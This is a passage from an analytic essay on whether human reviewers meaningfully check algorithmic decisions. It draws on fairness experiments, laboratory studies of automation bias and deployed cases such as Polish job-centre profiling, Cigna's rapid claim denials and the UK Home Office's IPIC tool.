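Persuasion can make a decision better or worse. If Maya's account of her operation is true, an officer who believes it may correct a mistaken refusal. Another applicant could invent an operation and get a loan he cannot repay. One of the holiday-rental interviewees acknowledged that owners might lie, but added that "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue". Applicants may still prefer a reviewer who can be misled to software that gives them no chance to explain.

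The hope of persuading someone cannot explain the whole fairness gap. In the second robot-court experiment, half of the participants read that John had a hearing, and the other half read that he did not. Chen and colleagues' regression estimates imply the following average fairness ratings.

| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |

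Participants rated the judge's procedure about half a point fairer even when there was no hearing and John had no chance to speak to the judge in person. The participants also had nothing to gain from his release. A person facing a decision may prefer a reviewer she hopes to influence, but observers call human decisions fairer for other reasons.

The table also helps explain why voice accounted for only 2% of the gap. Participants knew from the description whether John could speak, so replacing the judge with an algorithm did little to change his opportunity to speak. A hearing still raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points on average, and it raised them even when John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm.

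Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing before an algorithm was not appreciably less valuable than one before a human. The difference was not significant in either experiment, but in both the estimated benefit was smaller before the algorithm. The average difference, with more weight on the more precise estimate, is 0.17 points, with a standard error of 0.09. That is just short of significance at the 5% level, so people may well place some extra value on having a human listener.

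### Showing respect and compassion

People readily mention compassion when they talk about human decision-makers. Participants in workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues thought algorithmic decisions reduced it. Of the 21 holiday-rental owners, eight expected civil servants to try to understand the nuances of a case, and five mentioned qualities such as care, commitment and consideration.

When the owners interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues imagined contesting a decision, they wanted a reviewer who would listen and help find a solution. One did not want a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue", which suggests that people don't expect every human reviewer to be kind.

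The experiment with 223 people confirmed that a human helps. Yurrita and colleagues measured benevolence, meaning goodwill toward the owner affected by the decision, on a scale from −3 to 3. The civil servant who used AI scored −0.49, compared with −1.68 for the automated system. Both scores are negative, so on average participants still did not think that the civil servant wished the owner well.

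The researchers suggest that people may judge public authorities harshly because they cannot take their business elsewhere, or that participants thought a warning letter was too severe. The low score may therefore reflect views of a city enforcing its rules more than views of human reviewers in general.

Perceived benevolence also had no significant link to fairness after the researchers controlled for ability and integrity. In the robot-court experiment, the belief that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for only 12% of the gap. These results conflict with Merz and colleagues' finding that benevolence explained most of the differences between their decision-makers. Their cases were ethically sensitive, whereas the rental case was about enforcing a housing rule. People may consider kindness less relevant to fairness when someone may have broken a rule.

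Whether the decision affects participants personally may also matter. The interviewees rented out their homes and read a letter addressed to them. The experiment described another owner's case to people who were not selected for experience of renting out a home. Someone afraid of a fine may care more about compassion than a stranger does. If so, experiments with observers understate how much compassion matters to decision subjects.

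### Answering for the decision

A reviewer's signature at least appears to give Maya someone to hold responsible. There is less evidence that people value a reviewer for this reason. Woodruff and colleagues cite a British study in which members of the public heard expert evidence about automated decisions and valued accountability, but they may not have meant the individual reviewer's accountability.

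The holiday-rental owners agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and many resented having to prove their innocence. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation. One thought that city employees should challenge the AI's result before sending a letter.

Another owner proposed a way to do this. The city would contact owners before issuing a warning, explain the suspicion and discuss it with them. If the AI had made a mistake, the reviewer would stop it from flagging the same owner again. The reviewer would therefore need enough authority to change the system as well as the individual decision.

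Many owners did not trust the city to review itself. In interviews with Yurrita and colleagues, they asked for a third-party mediator, such as a watchdog with legal and technical knowledge. One wanted "Someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system." Similar distrust may have counted against the company-hired professional in Martin and Waldman's surveys.

In the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, the closest measure to accountability is perceived integrity, although an official can be principled without being accountable to anyone. In the interviews, 20 of the 21 owners judged integrity by how the AI reached its result, and nine by where its data came from. The researchers therefore varied whether the AI applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Neither change had a significant effect on its own.

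The civil servant, by contrast, raised integrity ratings considerably, according to an unplanned analysis. People's stated reasons did not predict which change would affect the ratings. Landlords who discuss their own case for an hour may notice details that a survey participant skims over, so the interviews were not necessarily misleading. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about treating the most common reasons in an interview as the most important causes.

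### Beliefs that rubber-stamping makes false

The civil servant in the rental experiment evaluates the AI's output in every case. Approval of that reviewer does not show what people would think if, for example, the officer at Maya's bank signed every recommendation without opening the file.

| What Maya believes about the officer | Whether it is true |
|---|---|
| The officer catches the software's errors | No; every error remains |
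| The officer considers circumstances missing from the data | No |
| Maya can persuade the officer | No, though someone else might consider an appeal |
| The officer treats Maya with respect | In manner perhaps, but without considering her case |
| The officer can be held to account | Possibly, since Maya can name the officer in a complaint |

In the robot-court experiment, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for about 57% of the fairness gap between a judge and an algorithm. Both beliefs would be false of this officer. If people approve of human review mainly for the same reasons, much of the approval this officer receives depends on a mistake. This inference draws on beliefs about judges who work alone, so it needs a direct test with reviewers.

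Maya would also have trouble discovering the mistake. An officer who rubber-stamps the decision can still show the qualities she can observe, such as politeness on the phone, so a pleasant conversation may strengthen her belief that the officer examined her file.

The belief that a human reviewer provides respect is the hardest to classify. A person who values courtesy for its own sake does benefit from a polite officer, even one who changes nothing. On the relational account of procedural justice, though, respect includes taking someone's case seriously, and an officer who listens to Maya's story after deciding to sign whatever she says is only pretending to do that.

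### How often people expect disagreement

A person can believe that reviewers catch errors without expecting them to disagree with the software often. Researchers did not ask participants in the robot-court experiments or the holiday-rental experiment how often they expected a reviewer to disagree with it. Participants in the rental experiment read that the civil servant would use their own judgment, and could have taken this to mean that the result would change in one case out of 100 or in one out of three.

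Researchers could work out a minimum from people's beliefs about accuracy. When each decision is either right or wrong and there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan,

gain in accuracy from review = share of recommendations corrected − share wrongly changed

The override rate includes both the recommendations that reviewers correct and those they make wrong, so it must be at least as large as the gain in accuracy. Someone who thinks the software is right 80% of the time and the reviewed decisions are right 90% of the time must expect reviewers to change at least 10% of recommendations. At a bank with an override rate of 3%, review can improve accuracy by at most three percentage points, so this person's belief would be wrong.

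Chen and colleagues collected accuracy estimates on a 0-to-100 scale, which would suit this calculation, but the estimates were for a judge and an algorithm working separately. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about hybrid procedures, but on a seven-point scale that does not convert into percentages. A survey would need to ask the same people how often they think the software is right on its own and how often they think the decision is right after human review.

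Researchers should also ask directly about mistakes, because a good reviewer of accurate software would rarely need to disagree with it. Participants could imagine 100 applicants whom the software has wrongly refused and estimate how many of those refusals an officer would overturn. Researchers could then compare these estimates with the share of errors that reviewers catch in cases where the correct decision is known.

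## Laboratory tests of what reviewers do with recommendations

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving people cases whose outcomes the researchers already know. Participants see an algorithm's recommendation, decide whether to depart from it, and submit an answer. Comparing these answers with those of people who work alone shows how the algorithm affects accuracy. To test the belief that a loan officer would catch the software's mistakes, researchers must compare the answers with the algorithm's own output and see whether reviewers improve on it.

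### Adjustments that made predictions worse

For *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova ran an experiment in autumn 2021 with 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich. Each participant saw profiles of 20 American high school students and predicted each student's percentile rank on a national mathematics test. Each profile contained nine facts, such as the student's favorite subject and family background. Before every five profiles, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and recommendations from an earlier participant. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

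A randomly chosen group of 108 people had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them freely. Those who could not adjust them chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust them raised that share by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale), but their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4 (p = .04).

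Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, even though the recommended number was already in the answer box, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. But they changed recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles from the truth less often than those with smaller errors (60% compared with 64%), and by a smaller amount.

This failure is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, and a large error usually means that a student did much better or worse than others with a similar profile, which nothing on the screen would have revealed. The experiment therefore shows what review adds when the reviewer knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. An officer who can ask Maya about her missed payment is in a better position to catch an error.

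The 7-point rise also does not measure perceived legitimacy, because participants were choosing help for their own predictions, which puts them in the officer's position, not Maya's. They still shared the public's faith in review. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75.

### Reliance that does not follow accuracy

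Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had already found that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. They proposed three requirements for people using an algorithm, who should predict more accurately than they would without it, rely on it more when it is more accurate, and treat people of different races alike. They then tested Mechanical Turk workers, 1,156 on bail cases and 732 on loans. Each worker estimated how likely each of 40 defendants was to miss court or be rearrested, or how likely each of 40 borrowers was to default.

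Green and Chen scored each estimate with the formula

score = 1 − (predicted risk − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a borrower a 30% risk of default scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| Who predicts | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
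| Person who predicts, sees the estimate, then predicts again | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People predicted more accurately with the algorithm than without it, but no more accurately than the algorithm alone. In the bail cases, even those who predicted twice scored 0.782, compared with 0.750 for people without the algorithm and 0.803 for the algorithm alone. They gained only about 60% of what they would have gained by copying the algorithm every time.

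Only the accuracy requirement was met. Participants could not judge their own or the algorithm's performance, and with one exception they did not rely on the algorithm more when its estimates were better. They also used it differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than that of unaided people, participants who were simply shown it gave it about half the weight in their answers for Black defendants but only 12% for White defendants. Green and Chen warn that judges and loan officers might behave differently from these participants.

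### Professionals and a discriminatory system

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

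About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The recommendations still changed whom they picked. Without AI, they somewhat favored women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory system they favored men. The discriminatory system also led them to disfavor Italian applicants.

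The professionals overrode almost half of the system's clear preferences, which is a high rate, but they did not single out the discriminatory ones. Warning them that the system used gender and nationality did not solve this.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were reluctant to use algorithmic advice (algorithm aversion) and overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The evidence for the second claim is mixed, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with either system.

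In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they would handle such choices at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An officer who puts the bank's interests first may correct errors that cost the bank money but leave alone those that harm only the applicant.

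### Evidence against general deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. If it were widespread, reviewers would be of little use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a later study with civil servants also found no general automation bias.

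In another of their studies, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Because the comparison was with a human expert, the absence of automation bias means only that participants did not favor the algorithm's advice over the expert's. They may still have followed bad advice from either. Sele and Chugunova found a small difference between model and human advice. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model than if it came from a person.

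Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer who reviews recommendations this way will reject a faulty one if their own view is sound, but will only become surer of a mistake they share with the system.

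People can also reject a wrong recommendation without correcting it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in one case its rating contradicted the statements. Only 25 people (17%) accepted the wrong rating, but 67 (45%) changed it to "medium" and 58 (39%) chose the rating that the statements supported. A record of overrides would include all 125 changes, though more than half left the defendant with a rating that the evidence did not justify.

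### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If a recommendation sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgment first. Green and Chen's participants were most accurate under this arrangement in both bail and loan cases. The gap between how far they departed from the algorithm for Black and White defendants also fell, from 2.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Part of the gain in accuracy came from practice. Even the answers they recorded before seeing the algorithm's estimate were better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its estimates for earlier cases.

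Agudo and colleagues tested the remedy on cases in which the AI was wrong. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating. The other half saw the rating and responded to it before giving their own judgment.

| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66% | 37% |
| Response to the AI's rating was correct | 43% | 34% |
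| Accepted the wrong rating | 14% | 20% |
| Moved it to "medium" | 43% | 46% |

Participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating initially made much better judgments, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it. The remaining difference (43% versus 34%) was not significant. A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, gave much the same result. About 31% of those who judged first corrected all three of the AI's mistakes, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's ratings first.

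Agudo and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice performed better and followed it less, though they did not resist it completely.

A bank that adopted this design would do well to keep the officer's first judgment and still take it into account after the software gives its recommendation. If the officer would approve Maya's loan and the software would refuse it, the bank could send her file to someone else. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar process in which the human decides first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or a committee settles any disagreement. This would help only if the auditor or committee could resist the software's influence better than the officer did, which the researchers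 did not test.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

More recent experiments have varied what reviewers see on screen. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports tests in which people checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score, or with evidence and reasoning, were less accurate than without help. Seeing the verdict alone did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Showing two contrasting arguments also seemed to reduce over-reliance. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer may mislead reviewers more than the answer alone, which is a problem for banks that plan to give officers explanations to help them spot errors.

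*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people considerably more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, Kim's bank sent low-confidence cases to a human, so how a bank presents those cases could matter a great deal.

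The most favorable result comes from a legal task. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but only if the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked these requirements with or without an AI assistant. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. Assisted people caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones they followed. On most requirements, they outperformed unassisted people by a wider margin than the assistant did, which implies that they also outperformed the assistant alone.

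People expect this kind of protection from a reviewer, and it may have appeared here because of the task. A reviewer can check the file to see whether a claim meets a requirement, but not to see whether a defendant will miss court. If so, an officer should be good at noticing that the software misread Maya's income but poor at noticing that it overestimated her risk of default. No one has yet tested this by giving the same reviewers both kinds of error.

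### Laboratory reviewers and working ones

Most laboratory participants have no training in the task, know only a few facts about each person and have little to lose. Sele and Chugunova's participants could lose a bonus of 15 Swiss francs, but they would not have to defend a prediction to a supervisor or face a student's complaint. A working reviewer, such as a loan officer, can request documents, call the applicant and recognize a kind of mistake that the software has made before.

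Expertise may help less than one would hope. Agudo and colleagues used laypeople partly because Green and Chen had found that laypeople behaved much like professionals. However, the review *Man and machine* (2026) cites evidence that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues studied professionals, but without real files, so their experiment could not show how professionals would use the case knowledge they have at work.

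In other ways, reviewing is easier in the laboratory than in the workplace. Participants had between three and 40 cases, with no queue of further cases waiting. They had complete authority to disagree, and no manager questioned them when they did. Wrong recommendations were also common (a third of those in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues), so participants were often reminded to stay alert. By contrast, Agudo and colleagues cite a report that Catalan officials disagreed with a prison risk tool only 3.2% of the time.

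*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends that researchers measure decision time, correction rates and the severity of errors. Most of the experiments gave participants plenty of time and authority but little information. Their results may therefore underestimate how well an officer who investigates Maya's file would do, but they probably overestimate how well an officer would do with the same few facts as the software and forty files to clear in an hour.

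## Records of human review in deployed systems

Employers' records may show how many recommendations reviewers changed or how long reviews took, but they rarely show how many recommendations were wrong. This limits what anyone can conclude from three well-known cases, in which critics accuse Polish job centers, a US health insurer and the UK Home Office of letting software make decisions that are nominally made by people.

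### Job centers in Poland

In 2014, Poland's public job centers began to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how a program scored the answers to 24 questions. The program took eight answers from data the job center already held, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and a counselor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, and job centers had nothing to offer most of them.

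Counselors were formally allowed to change the profile that the program produced. The Polish government stated that the counselor who held the interview made the final decision, in its reasons for a later bill, which were published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament.

Counselors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a 2015 letter from the labor ministry to job center directors that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Niklas (2019), in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, similarly puts the rate at just under one in 100. Yet 49.3% of counselors had changed a profile at least once, so many were evidently willing to disagree with the program, though they seldom did. This is compatible with the low overall rate because there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two.

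A counselor who disagreed with a profile had to type a justification to change it, and the ministry could inspect every change. The software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. According to Niklas, staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counselor had to ask.

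The ministry's handbook also told counselors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between an unemployed person's attitude and answers. The ministry worried that people would lie to get services, and it advised counselors to hide the list of possible answers from applicants. Counselors who changed a profile for this reason were guarding against false answers, so some of the 0.58% may have left people with less help than the software would have given them.

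### Discretion outside the override rate

Counselors could influence the outcome despite the low override rate, because they decided how to explain each question, whether to ask it at all and which of the fixed answers came closest to what the person said. One question, about what made it hard to find work, had 22 possible answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counselor chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search skills and self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

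Conditional answers posed a similar problem. Someone might be willing to commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the counselor had to decide within seconds whether this counted as readiness to commute. Each of these decisions could change the profile without appearing in the records as an override.

In a later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) conclude that staff were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to override it, but also worked around it without openly correcting it. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas found that many staff treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

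In the job centers, counselors exercised a good deal of judgment but rarely reviewed the result openly. Their judgment gave the unemployed little protection, because the unemployed could not see or correct the answers the counselor had ticked. One man told the researchers that the questions had caught him off guard and he did not know which profile he had.

The scheme ended for other reasons. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. The Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) records that the judges found the lack of a separate appeal against a profile constitutional. They struck down, with effect after 12 months, the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation. According to Niklas, the commissioner's main objection was that parliament should have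 specified by statute which data the tool could use.

The government then proposed to abolish profiling from 14 June 2019, the day before the regulation would lapse. It also cited its 2016 survey of 327 job centers, in which 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. None of this was a finding that counselors had reviewed too little.

### What an override rate cannot show

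The Polish rate of 0.58% would be right for a very accurate program, although it looks low. The table compares three reviewers of a hypothetical algorithm that makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 50 wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Errors corrected | New errors made | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
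| Overrides 50 recommendations at random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, on average 2.5 of the 50 random overrides correct an error and the other 47.5 turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reviewer who overrides at random therefore has the same override rate as the perfect reviewer, but leaves nearly twice as many errors as someone who approves every recommendation.

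More generally, for yes-or-no decisions,

errors left = initial errors + overrides × (1 − 2 × share of overrides that are correct)

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. If a system makes 50 errors and a reviewer overrides 50 of its decisions, 20 errors remain when 40 of the overrides are right. When only 25 are right, there are still 50 errors, the same number as without review.

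Polish counselors openly changed about six of every 1,000 profiles, so those changes corrected at most six errors. If the program had put 50 of those 1,000 people in the wrong profile, at least 44 would have stayed there unless counselors had already steered the answers used to assign profiles. If it had misplaced only six, the same rate could mean that counselors corrected every error and changed no correct profile.

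Such accuracy is hard to believe. In its reasons for the bill, the government cites an audit which found that, in most of the job centers inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions. The auditors thought this could lead to unsuitable profiles. The low override rate therefore probably reflects missed errors, though their number is unknown. A counselor choosing among three profiles could also replace one wrong profile with another, which the yes-or-no formula does not cover.

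An agency could estimate how many wrong recommendations its reviewers accept by taking a random sample of cases, both accepted and overridden, and having other staff decide them again without seeing the recommendation. Cases where the two decisions differ would deserve closer study. If the agency checked only overridden cases, it would miss the errors that reviewers had accepted.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

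The time a reviewer spends on a case can reveal more than the override rate. In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

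At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials by Cigna doctors would take 100 hours. That is enough time for careful work on only a small share of the claims, since spending two minutes on each of 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total, would use all 100 hours. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

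Formally, the doctor decided whether to deny a claim on medical grounds, a role Baum and Laux call a gate. According to Becker's, many US states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files. Nobody could have made an independent medical judgment about a particular patient in 1.2 seconds without the file, so the evidence that review was nominal is stronger here than in Poland.

The reported figures are weaker evidence that Cigna's denials were wrong. Cigna said it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can compare the test and diagnosis codes without a doctor's help. But the code on a claim may be wrong or omit something relevant in the patient's file, and a doctor who never opens the file cannot notice.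 The figures do not show how often this happened.

Cigna's reviewers were also short of time for cases they handled individually. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organization that campaigns for national health insurance, describes company dashboards from early 2022. The dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover an expensive treatment. Hospital discharge decisions were supposed to take four and a half minutes. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

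Patients could appeal, but appeals correct few errors when few people file them. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. These figures cover many insurers, so Cigna's own appeal rate may have differed.

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They allege that Cigna broke state insurance rules by relying on an algorithm called PxDx instead of carrying out a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

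### Making rejection harder than acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases its staff should consider next and what action to take. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the department said that the tool applies business rules and lists the results in order of priority. Staff then accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. The Home Office therefore maintains that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

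Privacy International, a campaign group, examined material disclosed about the tool and found two ways its design favors accepting its recommendations. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than to change a rejection.

In a hypothetical case, accepting a recommendation takes 30 seconds and rejecting it takes three minutes because rejection requires a written explanation. An official with 60 doubtful recommendations could accept them all in half an hour but would need three hours to reject them all. An official with a backlog might therefore accept a recommendation that neither convinces them nor seems clearly wrong. This incentive would exist even without targets for acceptance. Privacy International is concerned about the pressure to get through casework.

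Requiring officials to explain rejections may also deter them from overriding good recommendations on a whim, and it leaves a record that managers can use to improve the tool. The Home Office could keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance by requiring a short reason for acceptances too, at least in a random sample of cases. Staff might respond with stock phrases, so someone would have to compare the reasons with the files.

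The evidence against the Home Office concerns the design of its tool, whereas the evidence against the Polish job centers and Cigna concerns what reviewers did. Neither Privacy International's account nor the Home Office's statement reports what share of recommendations staff accept, how long they spend on them or how many errors they miss. Polish counselors also had to justify overrides in writing and rarely made any, but they were short of time and feared their supervisors, so their behavior does not show how much difference the written justification made.

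Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, challenges the processing of migrants' data by IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully. Because the complaint is about data protection more broadly, the regulator could decide it without settling whether officials really review the recommendations.

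### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, indicates that working reviewers can notice a system's mistakes. Child-welfare workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need a closer look. For a time, the system miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier involvement with child welfare, so workers saw erroneous scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), a study done in collaboration with the county's Department of Human Services, found that workers often resisted these scores.

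The likely reason, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes it, is that the workers had enough autonomy to look at the correct information in the county's data systems and take it into account. Polish counselors also had information that their program lacked, but they had only a few minutes per interview and saw a warning on the screen. The contrast suggests that access to information and authority to use it matter, although the systems differ in too many other ways to establish this.

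This is more informative than an override rate because researchers had a separate reason to regard particular scores as wrong, so they could check whether workers departed from those scores instead of only counting departures. However, selective resistance does not guarantee fewer errors overall. In the earlier example, the algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose a reviewer is 20 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, overriding 40% of the 50 wrong recommendations and 2% of the 950 right ones. The reviewer corrects 20 errors but makes 19 new ones, leaving 49 errors.

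The type of mistake also matters. Workers in Allegheny could look up the correct inputs, much as participants in the default-judgment experiment could check the file. But if the model had misjudged a family from correct inputs, the workers would have had no better figure to look up.

A worker who trusts a score that is too low may leave a child in danger, while one who trusts a score that is too high may start a needless investigation. *The State of AI Ethics Report* separates errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a bad recommendation. Reviewers might be good at preventing one kind of error and poor at preventing the other, so a county should count the two kinds separately.

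### Judges who depart from risk scores

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to depart from a risk score. If software recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, no one can observe whether he would have returned to court. If the judge releases someone the software rated too risky, the outcome can be observed. A simple count of good and bad outcomes therefore covers only released defendants. One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases by chance.

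*Man and machine* presents evidence that some judges outperform algorithms, which is a reason not to treat every departure from an algorithm as a mistake. Departures may still not help on average, since a few judges could be skilled while many others make decisions worse.

Judges' departures from software recommendations can also add racial disparity when override rates are the same for each group. Suppose software recommends release for 70 of 100 Black defendants and 70 of 100 White defendants who pose the same risk. A judge departs from ten recommendations in each group, detaining ten more Black defendants and releasing ten more White ones. The override rate is 10% in both groups, but the judge releases 60 Black defendants and 80 White defendants. To detect this, a court would have to record the direction of each departure and the defendant's race. Green and Chen's laboratory study gives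 a reason to check, because its participants, who were not judges, gave the algorithm's higher risk estimates more weight for Black defendants.

### Reactions when review looked nominal

If people approve of a reviewer because they think she examines their case, their approval should fall when they learn that she does not. The Polish, Cigna and Home Office cases could have tested this, but the available accounts contain no survey of decision subjects before and after the disclosures. They describe complaints, campaigns and a lawsuit, which show that some people objected but not how many.

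GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many unemployed people in Poland were dissatisfied with profiling, and that some tried to game the system or submitted formal complaints. They complained about profiling itself, which was secretive and could cut them off from help. GISWatch does not link their complaints to the news that counselors rarely changed a profile. People who did not know they had a profile could hardly have been reassured that a counselor could change it, or felt betrayed that counselors seldom did.

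The lawsuit against Cigna is the closest these records come to showing how people react to nominal review, since the plaintiffs object that doctors rejected claims without opening the files. But two plaintiffs cannot represent the 18 million people in the company's plans. They also had claims at stake, and an unfavorable outcome lowers perceived legitimacy whatever the procedure. Their objection shows that some patients care whether a doctor reads the file, but it does not show how much less legitimate a denial seems to patients who know that nobody did. In the UK, the complaint came from a campaign group, so it is weak evidence of what migrants think of the officials who handle their cases.

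The small number of appeals against US insurers is not evidence that patients accept the denials. PBS News Hour notes that most explanations for denials are vague. A patient may fail to appeal because she thinks the denial is fair, because she cannot tell what to dispute or because she is too ill to try. She may also assume that a doctor has already read her file, in which case the appearance of review would discourage an appeal that might lead to a real review.

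## Blame for the person who signs

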